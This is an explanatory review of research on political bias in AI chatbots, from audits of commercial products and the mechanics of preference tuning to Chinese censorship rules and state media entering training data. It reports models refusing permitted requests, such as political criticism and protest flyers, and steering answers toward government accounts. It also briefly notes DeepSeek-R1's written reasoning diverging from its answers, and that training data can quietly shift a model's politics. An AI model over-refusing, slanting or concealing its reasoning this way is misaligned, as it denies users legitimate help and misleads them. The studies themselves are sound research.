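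The answers shifted towards the user's own side by 0.10 standard deviations, or a little under a tenth of a point on the judges' scale. On average, that is equivalent to about one answer in twelve moving by a single point, which is too small a shift for a user to notice. The differences seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, and the researchers found no substantial change in tone or sources. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in 2 of 576 answers to questions about whom to vote for.

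This test is the most realistic and its results are the least alarming, but they are preliminary and cover one product over four days. The participants agreed to install the extension and could hide parts of the answers, so the sample may have left out people with more extreme or private conversations. Turning memory off does not make an account anonymous, so the true effect of information about the user may be somewhat larger than 0.10.

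GPT-5.5 nearly always took a side on abortion in Timoneda's test, while ChatGPT almost never took one on the Senate races. ChatGPT may be more cautious than the model behind it, but recommending a candidate is also more conspicuous than giving an opinion on abortion, and OpenAI has more reason to prevent it. Researchers would need to ask GPT-5.5 and ChatGPT the same questions to tell which explanation is right.

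### Where the tests agree

Scores vary widely between tests, but Google's models were more balanced than OpenAI's in the partisan ratings, in Anthropic's mirrored prompts and in the Post's test. In Timoneda's conversations about abortion, Google's model never took a position and OpenAI's nearly always did. The order was the same across different methods, judges and model versions, so the difference is probably real. It also shows that chatbots' answers need not lean left, though Google's balance comes with many more refusals in some settings.

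xAI has no such consistency. Its models looked left-leaning to partisans in 2025, even-handed in Anthropic's test, mostly left-leaning in the Post's and conservative on abortion in Timoneda's. Some of this reflects changes between versions. Grok 4.3 was the model in both of the last two tests, however, so its slant also varies by topic, and no single score can describe it.

The first premise of the Orwellian charge is that chatbots substantially restrict or slant political content. Tests support this premise better for some products and tasks than for others. Several leading models lean left when asked for a brief verdict through the API, but the same companies' models mostly give both sides similar help with essays. In the consumer version of ChatGPT, the measured effect of the user's own politics was slight.

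AI judges are a weak point in nearly all of this evidence. Sakhawat and colleagues found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning, and correctly identified 19.2 per cent of far-left content but only 2.0 per cent of far-right content. A judge that makes these errors would exaggerate a left-leaning slant and overlook a right-leaning one. Using two judges from different companies helps only if they make different mistakes. Timoneda's judges agreed with each other in 94 per cent of cases, but only 78 per cent of the scores in a sample were within one point of a human coder's.

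The risk is smaller when the judge's task is simple. The Post's AI judge only had to identify which side's arguments appeared in about 30 words of text, and it agreed with the reporter 98 per cent of the time. The risk matters more for the Princeton audit, where the whole effect is smaller than a tenth of a point. But a judge that rated everything too far left would do so whether memory was on or off, so most of that error would cancel out in the comparison.

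Answers can also mislead without being slanted. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Ninety per cent of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Because that figure combines three different faults, it is weak evidence about bias alone. The study's figure for accuracy is clearer, with nearly 36 per cent of the answers about elections containing at least one factual error. A wrong claim about a candidate's record could easily matter more to a voter than a slight change of emphasis.

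## Whether tuning causes the political lean

Audits of finished chatbots can show that their answers lean left, but not which stage of training caused it. To find out, researchers compare models before and after tuning, or train their own and change one factor at a time. They mostly use small open-weight models, because outsiders cannot get the untuned versions of the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their results seem to conflict. Some studies find that tuning creates the lean, another finds that the lean is already in the training text, and one finds that tuning makes a partisan model neutral.

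### How a small majority becomes a near-uniform answer

Preference training can turn a weak preference among raters into a strong lean. Suppose a user asks whether the minimum wage should rise. The model has two possible answers, A in favour and B against, and gives each half the time. Raters compare the two, and 60 per cent prefer A.

The reward model gives each answer a score, written r(A) and r(B). It usually learns the scores through the Bradley-Terry formula, which assumes that the gap between two scores determines how often raters choose one answer over the other:

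share of raters preferring A = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. A gap of zero gives an even split. A 60 per cent share requires a gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, where ln is the natural logarithm, the inverse of exp.

Training then pushes the model towards answers with high scores, but charges a penalty for moving away from the starting point. The symbol β (beta) sets the size of the penalty, so a large β keeps the model close to where it began. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, set out this objective in its standard form. The best trade-off between score and penalty is:

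new odds of A = old odds of A × exp([r(A) − r(B)] / β)

The odds of A are the chance of A divided by the chance of B. With β = 0.1, the multiplier is about 58, so even odds become 58 to 1 and the model gives answer A about 98 per cent of the time. That value of β is realistic, because *Digital Pantheon* (2026) used it to train Google's Gemma 3 to speak for political parties.

The next table shows how often the model would give answer A under other conditions, always starting from even odds.

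| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |

With β = 1, the model merely reproduces the raters' split. The starting odds matter too. If the model gave answer A 10 per cent of the time before training, a 60 per cent majority for A and β = 0.1 would raise that to about 87 per cent.

The calculation is idealized. It assumes that the reward model has learned the raters' split exactly and that training reaches the best possible trade-off, though developers often stop earlier. It also allows only two answers. A real model could write a third answer that covers both sides, and if raters slightly preferred it, the same arithmetic would make the model give that balanced answer almost every time. The formula explains how a lean could become strong, but not why it would be to the left.

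### When raters see little disagreement

The example also assumes that raters compare answers that disagree about politics. Bhatia and colleagues found that in standard preference data, most of the answers being compared do not. They tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and tested them repeatedly during training. The 550 test questions covered 11 topics and included "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

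Most of the models' stances formed early in instruction tuning. Training the smallest Llama model on WildChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot, raised its share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, almost all of it in the first tenth of the run. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks, left neutrality almost unchanged and raised support for immigration by 15 points. The replies in WildChat came from GPT-3.5, which often avoided taking sides, so a developer who trains on such conversations may be copying another company's caution.

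Preference training usually changed the stances less, because the preferred and rejected answers tended to take the same side. In terms of the worked example, the reward gap on the political question was close to zero. But there were exceptions, including one method that raised support on climate change by 27 points.

Bhatia and colleagues then built preference data in which the two answers clearly conflicted, and this time training could change the models' stances. *Digital Pantheon* also used contrasting answers. Instruction tuning made Gemma sound like a party member, but the model still tended to answer neutrally. Preference training then marked partisan answers as better than neutral ones, which moved the model towards the party's positions. Preference training can therefore create a political lean, but whether it did so in a particular chatbot depends on the comparisons used, which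 developers rarely publish.

### Models before and after tuning

*Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025) and *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) attribute the lean mainly to tuning. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) finds that most base models already lean in the same direction. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) reports a mild lean before tuning and a larger one afterwards. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) finds that tuning replaces partisan text with balanced text.

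| Study | Models | Test | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulborn and colleagues | Llama, Falcon and Mistral, 7 to 40 billion parameters | 89 survey statements, mostly with free-text replies | About 0 on a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right) | Left, at most about halfway to the extreme |
| Aldahoul and colleagues | Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B | One-word answers to US survey questions | Mostly near the centre | 1.0 to 3.4 points further left, near strong Democrats |
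| Ceron and colleagues | OLMo 3 7B at several stages, plus two other base models | 239 statements from European voting guides | OLMo 3 leans left, with no clear stance on 2 of 8 issues | Same direction on the issues, different strength |
| Rozado | Several base models and 20 chatbots | Political quizzes and three measures of open text | Centrist on quizzes, mildly left in open text | Left on all four measures |
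| Tam | Llama 3.1 8B | 84 unfinished sentences | Partisan text in both directions | Balanced text |

Faulborn and colleagues worded each statement three ways, combined it with ten different instructions and ran every combination three times on 11 models, which gave 88,110 answers. Tuned versions leaned further left than base versions in all three open-weight families. OpenAI's GPT-4 came out near the centre, so a tuned model need not lean much. The base models' scores were unstable. For example, one Llama base model looked moderately left-wing when asked to give an opinion, but strongly right-wing when told "Please respond to the provided statement."

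Aldahoul and colleagues asked base and tuned models whether they supported or opposed policies in a large American election survey, then placed them on the same scale as the survey's respondents. On the 2022 questions, strong Democrats averaged −3.06 and strong Republicans about +4.2. Tuning moved Qwen 3.4 points to the left and Falcon 2.9. Llama moved only 1.0, because its base version was already at −1.73.

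Base models often fail to answer such questions properly. Aldahoul and colleagues had to drop a fourth model, Mistral Nemo, because its base version always chose the first option. The other three base models mostly gave the same answers when the order changed, so their scores are not just noise. They scored near the centre because they gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers, which cancelled out, not because their answers were moderate. After tuning, their answers were about as ideologically consistent as those of strong partisans.

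Tuning need not shift a model's lean equally on every issue. Base models answer survey questions poorly, so *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) puts completed survey questions into the prompt. Tuning had a small or moderate effect on most of the paper's seven target questions. On some it reversed the model's lean, as it did for two Llama models on stay-at-home parenting. With so few questions, this is weak evidence against an overall shift.

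### What the training text contributes

Ceron and colleagues first sampled documents from the training text and had language models label each one as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. In the text used to train base models, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.7 and 2.6 to 1. They also examined the tuning data for OLMo 3, whose developer, unusually, publishes the data for each stage of training. These data contained less political text, but the imbalance was greater, at 6.3 to 1 for instruction tuning and 4.5 to 1 for preference training. The labelling models missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger.

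Ceron and colleagues then compared each model's stances on eight policy issues, including migration and welfare, with the balance of support and opposition in its training documents. The average correlation was 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. The base version of OLMo 3 already reached about 0.91, and the instruction-tuned version reached 0.96 with its own tuning data. They infer that the base model had largely learned the pattern before tuning began.

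However, the correlation would stay the same if tuning made all of a base model's stances three times as strong, so the result is better evidence about the direction of the lean than about its strength. It is also based on only eight issues, and nobody changed the training text to see whether the model's answers would change with it. For Pythia, the oldest of the three models, the correlation was 0.66 and not statistically significant.

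The rival findings can be reconciled. Base models learn arguments from both sides, though more of their training text comes from the left, and they give an erratic mix of views when asked for one. Tuning makes their answers more consistent, usually toward the side with more training text. This is probably the best reading of the evidence, but it leaves open how much of the change comes from strengthening what the base model had learned and how much comes from the tuning data, which is even more lopsided.

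### How much forced-choice tests explain

Tam argues that the reported lean may come from forced-choice tests, which make a model pick a side even if it would normally give a balanced answer. Results for Llama 3.1 fit this explanation. When the tuned 70-billion-parameter version had to support or oppose policies in one word, it answered much like a strong Democrat. But when Tam gave the tuned 8-billion-parameter version the words "Abortion access in America should be", it described the subject as complex and sensitive, and offered to summarise the main arguments.

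The base version of the smaller model was far more partisan, though it didn't consistently favor one side. It continued the abortion sentence with "a right, not a privilege", but wrote that Medicare for All would "be a disaster for the American people". This matches the mix of liberal and conservative answers that Aldahoul and colleagues found in other base models.

Tam also examined the long lists of numbers that the model uses internally to represent text. Using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, Tam found a direction in these numbers that separates Republican from Democratic language. The 84 prompts spanned 1.75 along this direction in the base model and only 0.40 in the tuned one. Tam then altered the numbers during generation to favour anti-Biden rhetoric. The base model then produced text calling federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the tuned model still produced a neutral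 description.

According to Tam, tuning leaves the partisan structure intact but disconnects it from what the model writes. The disconnection is incomplete, because in earlier work, pushing the tuned model along the whole partisan direction made it write partisan text. Tam suspects that a user's politics could have a similar effect as a conversation goes on. The study covers one small model from 2024. Tam located the direction in the tuned version, so the base model's scores cannot be read as left or right. They show how much tuning narrowed the range, but not whether it removed a lean.

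Models may also take sides when a test does not force them to. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to react to 4,600 posts by politicians from 23 countries, with "neutral" as an option. Most of the models still tended to support posts from Ukrainian political groups and oppose those from Russia's ruling party, though this pattern is not a left-wing lean.

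The test format cannot explain the whole lean. Nine of the ten instructions that Faulborn and colleagues used allowed a free-text reply, and the tuned models still leaned left. Rozado asked models for thousands of policy recommendations and comments on public figures, then counted two-word phrases typical of each party in Congress. All the chatbots wrote more like Democrats than like Republicans. Some of that may reflect ordinary English, since "health insurance" is more common than "balanced budget". But a separate AI judge also rated most of the chatbots' recommendations as left-leaning, and the chatbots wrote more warmly about left-wing politicians.

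Forced choice also cannot explain why models so often pick the same side. Tam says that their default answers happen to match positions the tests count as progressive, but this describes the lean without explaining it. Forced-choice tests may still exaggerate how often users see one-sided answers.

### What reward models learn

Researchers can also look for the source of the lean in reward models, which score answers directly and so make preferences easy to measure. In a 2024 paper, *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues tested three open reward models on 13,855 pairs of statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. All three gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

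One possible explanation was that raters reward accuracy and accurate statements tend to sound left-wing. To test this, Fulay and colleagues trained new reward models solely to prefer true statements to false ones. They used four collections of facts, from school science to Wikipedia entries, and removed the few political examples. These models favoured left-leaning statements in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and model size.

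This does not show that left-wing opinions are more accurate. The lean was strong on labour unions, where many disagreements are about values, and on taxes the models preferred the conservative statements. Fulay and colleagues checked whether the true and false statements differed in style in the same way as the left- and right-leaning ones. That could explain the results for one collection of statements but not for the others. The base models, from the Pythia family, may also have contributed. They learned from text in which Ceron and colleagues later counted 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. A reward model built on one of them could associate truth with the political language that surrounded it in that text, although nobody has tested this explanation.

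*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that the starting point matters. The researchers had reward models score every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Google's Gemma tended to favour words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Meta's Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement and choice, such as "freedom".

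The developers' raters might have had different tastes, so Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from both bases with identical settings and data. The gap narrowed at first but did not close after 77,000 comparisons. With a different dataset, about 100,000 comparisons removed most of it, but when the team added models built on Alibaba's Qwen, a gap remained after 100,000. The experiment isolates the base model as a cause, which comparing finished models cannot do, but it is not direct evidence of a left-wing lean because "love" and "freedom" are not party positions.

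In the worked example, the reward gap therefore reflects both the raters' choices and what the reward model inherited. Suppose raters split evenly on the minimum wage, but the reward model starts with a preference of 0.2 for answer A and keeps it. With β = 0.1, the assistant would give answer A about 88 per cent of the time, even though the raters were balanced.

### Political shifts from non-political data

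A political lean can also come from training examples that seem to have little to do with it. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions, using answers that favoured free markets for one version and answers that favoured the left for another. The answers were factually defensible, named no parties or politicians, and passed OpenAI's moderation checks.

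The two versions then moved in opposite directions on subjects outside economics, including criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste. An AI judge scored answers from 0 to 1, and the average shift was 0.186 to the right for one version and 0.168 to the left for the other. Judges from three other providers produced almost the same pattern. Training on a taste for country music also moved the model's politics to the right, while training on a taste for pop, indie and hip-hop moved them to the left.

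Graham and colleagues think that the model infers what sort of person would write the examples and then answers other questions as that person. But models trained on right-wing economics also became more likely to choose "right" and "starboard" in questions about physical directions, so some of the effect may be simple word association.

More practical datasets had similar effects. Training on 62 business and finance questions with slanted answers produced about three-quarters of the shift from the economics data. Training on 50 examples of workplace advice that stressed systemic causes and the affected employee's perspective moved the model 0.152 to the left. A developer who collected advice like this to make a chatbot more considerate could change its politics by accident.

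The effect is probably weaker in commercial training, where any one subject is a tiny part of the data. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of general material, the left-wing version kept about half its shift and the right-wing version kept less. Gemma 3 moved only 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. On a separate test based on public opinion surveys, GPT-4.1 moved in the expected directions, but by no more than 0.04.

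Even the version trained on balanced economics answers ended up to the right of the original GPT-4.1. The answers may have had a slight conservative slant that their writers missed, or GPT-4.1 may have started left of centre, so that balanced examples moved it toward the centre. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because it measures every shift relative to the original model.

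### Training for consistency

Tuning can also make a model treat the two sides more alike. Phan and colleagues, who used mirrored requests to show that GPT-5.5 treated Islam and Christianity unequally, turned their test into a training method. They applied it to Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters, using roughly 1,000 prompts.

About half of the prompts rewarded direct, useful help, whichever side the user asked about. The rest rewarded balanced framing. For each topic in this second group, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer, and the trained model earned the most for an answer midway between them. The method multiplied the balance score by a helpfulness score, so the model could not succeed by refusing everything, because an unhelpful answer earned nothing even if it was perfectly balanced.

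| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced tone and framing across mirrored requests | 20.9% | 61.5% |
| Helpfulness on the same requests | 51.6% | 95.1% |
| Even-handedness on Anthropic's public test | 82% | 98% |

The improvement on Anthropic's test is the most convincing, because its prompts differ considerably from those used in training. GPT-5.5, which was not the judge used in training, scored the other two measures, so the model had not simply learned to produce answers that the training judge scored highly. The training also affected a task outside politics. Before training, the model's choices implied a higher value for the lives of white people than for those of other racial groups, and afterwards the implied values were much closer to equal.

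A system prompt was less effective. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude models Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness, balance improved but helpfulness fell by about as much.

Tone and framing were still far from fully consistent after training. The method also depends on the pairs of model answers that Gemini wrote. If its left-leaning answers were mild and its right-leaning ones extreme, the midpoint between them would be off-centre, and training would teach the chatbot to treat that midpoint as balanced. The topics came from American and other Western politics. Each test was a single exchange, so the method may not prevent a chatbot from drifting towards a user's views over a long conversation. Still, the experiment shows that turning a base model into an assistant does not inevitably give it a political lean.

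### Whether safety tuning is responsible

Critics who warn of an Orwellian information environment blame safety tuning in particular, but no study has isolated its effect on political lean. Studies that compare a base model with its finished version can't separate the effects of safety tuning from those of other training. The finished model has learned to follow instructions, write in the style that raters like and refuse dangerous requests, and any of these could affect its politics. Fulay and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that developers often use preference data to train for helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness together, which makes it hard to tell which of them causes a political shift.

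Comparing one stage of training with the next does not solve the problem. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of safety training in many languages, found that base models refuse almost nothing, while instruction-tuned models refuse reliably. Models therefore acquire most of their refusals in the same stage that, according to Bhatia and colleagues, sets most of their stances.

OLMo 3 shows how comparing training stages could mislead. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured how often 12 versions of the model gave unsafe answers. In the branch that became the ordinary assistant, the rate on one test of harmful requests was lowest after instruction tuning, at 3.0 per cent. It rose after preference training, and later training only partly reversed the rise. A political lean that peaked after instruction tuning would therefore fit the view that safety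 tuning caused it, but it would also fit the view that political content did, because that stage had the most lopsided political content.

The indirect evidence is mixed. The workplace advice in Graham and colleagues' experiment moved GPT-4.1 to the left, and it resembles the guidance on discrimination and respect that some companies classify as safety. But that advice has much more political content than a refusal to help with a bomb. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that political censorship and the refusal of dangerous requests are separate inside most models tested. Google's models also have safety tuning, but they were more balanced than OpenAI's in several audits, so safety tuning does not always produce a strong lean, though it might still contribute to one.

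An easy first test could use existing models. *How I Aligned Your Model* added safety examples to fixed versions of several models, so researchers could ask each model political questions before and after that training. However, most of those models had already had some safety tuning, and the added training often included general instructions. A proper test would start from one base model, such as OLMo 3, and one set of instruction examples with the political and safety content removed. Researchers would then train four versions of the model that differ only in what is added to that set.

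| Version | Added examples | What it would test |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Harmless requests with ordinary helpful replies | Whether extra training alone shifts the model |
| Dangerous requests | Refusals to help with weapons, fraud and hacking | Safety tuning in the narrow sense |
| Social harms | Limits on hate speech, stereotypes and disinformation | The broader policies that companies also call safety |
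| Mirrored social harms | The same limits, with examples matched across political sides | Whether one-sided examples cause the shift |

All four versions would need the same number of added examples, of similar length and tone, because Graham and colleagues found that tone alone can change the size of a shift. The researchers would train each version several times from different random starting points to tell a real effect from chance. They would also check that each of the three safety versions had learned to refuse what its examples covered, because a null result would mean little if the safety tuning had not worked.

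The political test could combine mirrored requests, open policy questions and a forced-choice questionnaire, with judges who do not know which version wrote each answer. Researchers could then give every version the same preference training to see whether it magnified any differences. Because a small model may behave differently from a commercial one, a developer such as OpenAI or Google would ideally repeat the experiment on its own base model.

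If the version trained on dangerous requests moved left of the control, that would directly support the critics' charge against safety tuning. If only the version trained on unmatched examples about social harms moved left, the choice of examples would be the likely cause, and a developer could correct it without weakening refusals to help with weapons.

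## Who can change the answers: governments and company owners

A chatbot can acquire a political lean without anyone intending it, but governments and company owners can also change its answers on purpose. A government can order developers to make their models give an approved account of events. Its propaganda can also enter the training data of models it does not regulate, because developers train them on text from the web. The owner of an AI company can have a chatbot's system prompt rewritten in minutes. These powers are relevant to the third premise of the Orwellian charge, that a few actors control the tuning and can change it unseen.

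### China's rules for chatbots

China controls chatbots' answers most directly. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". Pan and Xu explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that the Measures ban content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before it opens to the public. According to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, 611 AI services and 306 apps had registered by November 2025. The regulator audits how models answer politically sensitive questions, and it can fine companies or shut them down.

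*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, lists 31 risks that developers must control. It took effect on 1 November 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped to draft it.

| Stage | What the standard expects |
|---|---|
| Training text | Developers reject any source if more than 5 per cent of its content is "illegal and unhealthy" |
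| Safety tuning | The examples cover all 31 risks |
| Answers | At least 90 per cent of sampled answers contain none of the 31 risks |
| Test questions | At least 2,000, updated monthly |
| Refusals | At least 500 questions that the model must refuse and 500 that it must not |
| Keyword list | At least 10,000 entries, updated weekly |
| Users | The service warns that it may suspend people who keep entering forbidden content |

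The numbers for the question banks and the keyword list may be less binding than the others, because they come from an appendix of reference methods. Georgetown University's translators also doubt that China can enforce the standard's stricter parts, because Chinese AI companies compete so fiercely.

The first group of risks, under the heading of socialist core values, includes subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, terrorism, pornography and false information. Most of the other risks, such as discrimination, defamation and breaches of privacy, would be familiar from Western usage policies. The standard treats them all as matters of *anquan*, Chinese for both "safety" and "security", so a developer who trains a model to protect the national image is doing safety tuning in the official sense. China's rules openly combine safety with politics, while critics of American companies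 suspect them of using safety as a cover for politics.

The standard also restricts refusals. A model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously try to draw out illegal content, and it must answer everything else, including some questions about China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs". A chatbot that refuses every question mentioning the Communist Party would therefore fail the test, and so would one that answers with blunt criticism. The easiest way for a developer to pass is to steer answers by having the model respond fully and give the official account.

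### What audits of Chinese models find

Alibaba's Qwen models have changed in the way these rules encourage. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* reports that a model from April 2025 refused four of 16 sensitive questions in Chinese, while two models from February 2026 refused none. Over the same period, the average score for steering towards the Communist Party's account rose from 4.83 to the maximum of 5. The exact figures mean little, because there were so few questions and an AI judge gave the steering scores. Refusals had not been falling steadily, since an earlier Qwen model had refused only one question. Still, anyone who counted only refusals would have concluded that Alibaba had stopped censoring its models.

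The researcher tested versions that anyone can download, so the steering did not depend on a filter run by Alibaba. Companies that build products on the model, including those abroad, therefore get the steering too. But the rules do not produce the same answers in every model. GLM-4, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, answered 88 per cent of the sensitive questions in Chinese accurately, while an older Qwen model answered 94 per cent of them with propaganda. Political censorship is separate from safety refusals inside most of the models, so a developer could probably remove the censorship and keep the refusals, even though Chinese regulators call both safety.

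Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 and 2025, in 100 separate conversations each. Many of the questions were about events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, or people whose Wikipedia pages they had blocked. When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of them, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent.

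Some of the answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models. However, the Chinese models BaiChuan and ChatGLM were no less accurate than the American ones. Language models also often invent facts about obscure people, so a false answer is weaker evidence of censorship than a refusal.

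The refusals could also come from the training data, because Chinese models learn from Chinese text, which censors have already stripped of much sensitive material. Pan and Xu tested this by asking the same questions in English. The models refused somewhat less, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. The gap between the two countries' models also narrowed on 30 less sensitive topics, which would not be expected if the Chinese models were simply worse. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study released before the Measures took effect, refused least, though one early model is weak evidence. Pan and Xu stress that they have not proved that regulation caused the refusals, but it is the most likely explanation.

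*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek-R1, found few outright refusals. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and on sensitive questions the two often differed. They differed most when a question mentioned the Chinese government or used language that might mobilise people.

When Liu and colleagues asked models for help with lawful political activity, the models also refused requests to mobilise people most often. Chinese models refused 86 per cent of the requests set in China, 24 per cent of identical ones set in a foreign democracy and 29 per cent of those set in invented towns. Across all three settings, they refused an average of 24 per cent of requests to express support for the government and 54 per cent of requests to organise people in its support. For opponents of the government, the figures were 42 and 66 per cent.

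Political scientists found a similar pattern on Chinese social media, where censors often tolerated harsh criticism but removed posts that could bring crowds together. Rulers have a reason to allow some criticism, because they can learn from it about corrupt officials and failing policies. The chatbots were less selective and refused 42 per cent of requests that criticised the government without organising anyone. They can distinguish criticism from mobilisation. When Liu and colleagues asked the four models to classify the requests instead of fulfilling them, three correctly labelled 95 per cent of the critical ones as involving no mobilisation. The fourth, Doubao, refused to classify many of the requests to organise people in China. A developer probably risks more by letting a forbidden answer through than by blocking a permitted one, which would explain the excess refusals.

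### Why Western models decline some requests about China

Most Western models answer factual questions about China normally. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* paired sensitive questions about China with similar ones about Western history, matching the killings at Tiananmen Square, for example, with those at Kent State University. The GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama models treated the two sets about equally, and Amazon's Nova was the only Western model with a large gap. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models with 50 factual claims critical of China, and ten of the models treated the claims much like any other political topic. Claude Opus 5 complied with 83 per cent of the requests about China and 70 per cent of the harmless ones used for comparison, so it was cautious about politics in general rather than China.

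Claude Sonnet 4 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused all five requests for a protest flyer against Xi Jinping in the Oversight Board's test, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused three, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*.

Answering a question about Tiananmen takes only information that any encyclopedia contains, while writing the flyer means attacking a living person on behalf of a protest, in a country that imprisons people for protesting. Several kinds of caution may add up, including caution about targeting real individuals, producing campaign material and endangering the user, though none of them has to come from a rule about China.

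Liu and colleagues' results support this explanation. The American models refused almost nothing except requests to organise people in China. The published averages imply that they refused about a quarter of such requests in support of the government and about two-thirds of those against it. Refusals were common only when a request involved organising people in China against the government, as a flyer against Xi does.

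The developers' rules may add to the effect. The Oversight Board notes that Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and others tell their users not to break local laws. A model trained on such rules might apply Chinese law to a request about China, even if the user is in Australia. One reply from Llama 4 Maverick included the warning that criticism of government leaders could be "sensitive or illegal" in China. Such a reply is weak evidence, and nobody outside the companies has shown which rule or training example is responsible. Osmonbekov points out that the research does not show that Beijing deliberately manipulated the American companies' models.

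### State media in the training text

A government can influence foreign models without contacting their developers. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues argue that this is already happening. They carried out six studies, five on China and one on 37 countries.

| Study | What the researchers did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
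| 1 | Searched 189 million Chinese web documents in a public training dataset for text from state-scripted or state-selected news | 1.64 per cent matched, and up to 24 per cent of those on some political subjects |
| 2 | Gave commercial models the first ten words of typical state-media phrases | The models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases from memory |
| 3 | Trained Meta's Llama 2 on additional state-scripted news | After 6,400 articles, it gave a more pro-government answer than before almost 80 per cent of the time |
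| 4 | Asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and English | In 75 per cent of GPT-3.5's pairs, human raters judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China |
| 5 | Repeated the comparison with questions from real users | The Chinese answers were again more favourable |
| 6 | Compared answers in English and in the national language for 37 countries | The less free a country's press, the more the national language favoured its government |

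The first study found that web documents matching official text were about 41 times as common as pages from Chinese Wikipedia. Only 12 per cent of them came from known government or news sites, because other sites had copied the text. A developer who blocked the official sites would therefore miss most of these documents. Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, says in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) that language models "separate the message from the messenger". Readers may therefore trust a sentence from a chatbot that they would distrust in a party newspaper.

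Only the third study tested the effect of changing a model's training. Waight and colleagues trained copies of Llama 2 on three kinds of Chinese text: news scripted by the government, other state-controlled news on the same subjects and dates, and a random sample of Chinese web pages. All three made the answers more favourable to the government, and the scripted news had the largest effect. When asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democratic country. The effect was strongest in Chinese and also appeared in Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese.

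This experiment used a small model that had seen little Chinese text before, and commercial developers mix in far more material from other sources. For GPT and Claude, the evidence comes from comparing answers in different languages. People who write in Chinese may think better of China than people who write in English, with or without propaganda, and a model would pick that up. To reduce this problem, Waight and colleagues looked beyond China to countries where at least 70 per cent of a language's speakers live, so that the national media would probably supply much of the training text in that language. If models merely absorbed national pride, answers in the national language should favour the government about as often in free countries as in unfree ones. They did not, and in some of the freest countries they were slightly less favourable than answers in English.

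The results show how often one answer was more favourable than another, but not by how much, so a slightly warmer description of Xi counts the same as a page of slogans. The influence falls mainly on people who ask in the language of a country with a controlled press. China has blocked ChatGPT since 2023, so the people asking in Chinese are mostly outside the mainland. In other countries with controlled media, citizens who turn to a foreign chatbot to avoid the state's account may receive a milder version of it.

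Waight and colleagues believe that the influence has so far been unintentional, although they did not test this. The scripted articles came from the Chinese government's ordinary control of the press, which long predates chatbots. But any government can now see that text it publishes for free may end up in a model's answers. Independent newspapers often charge readers, and some are suing AI companies to keep their articles out of training data, which could increase state media's share of that data.

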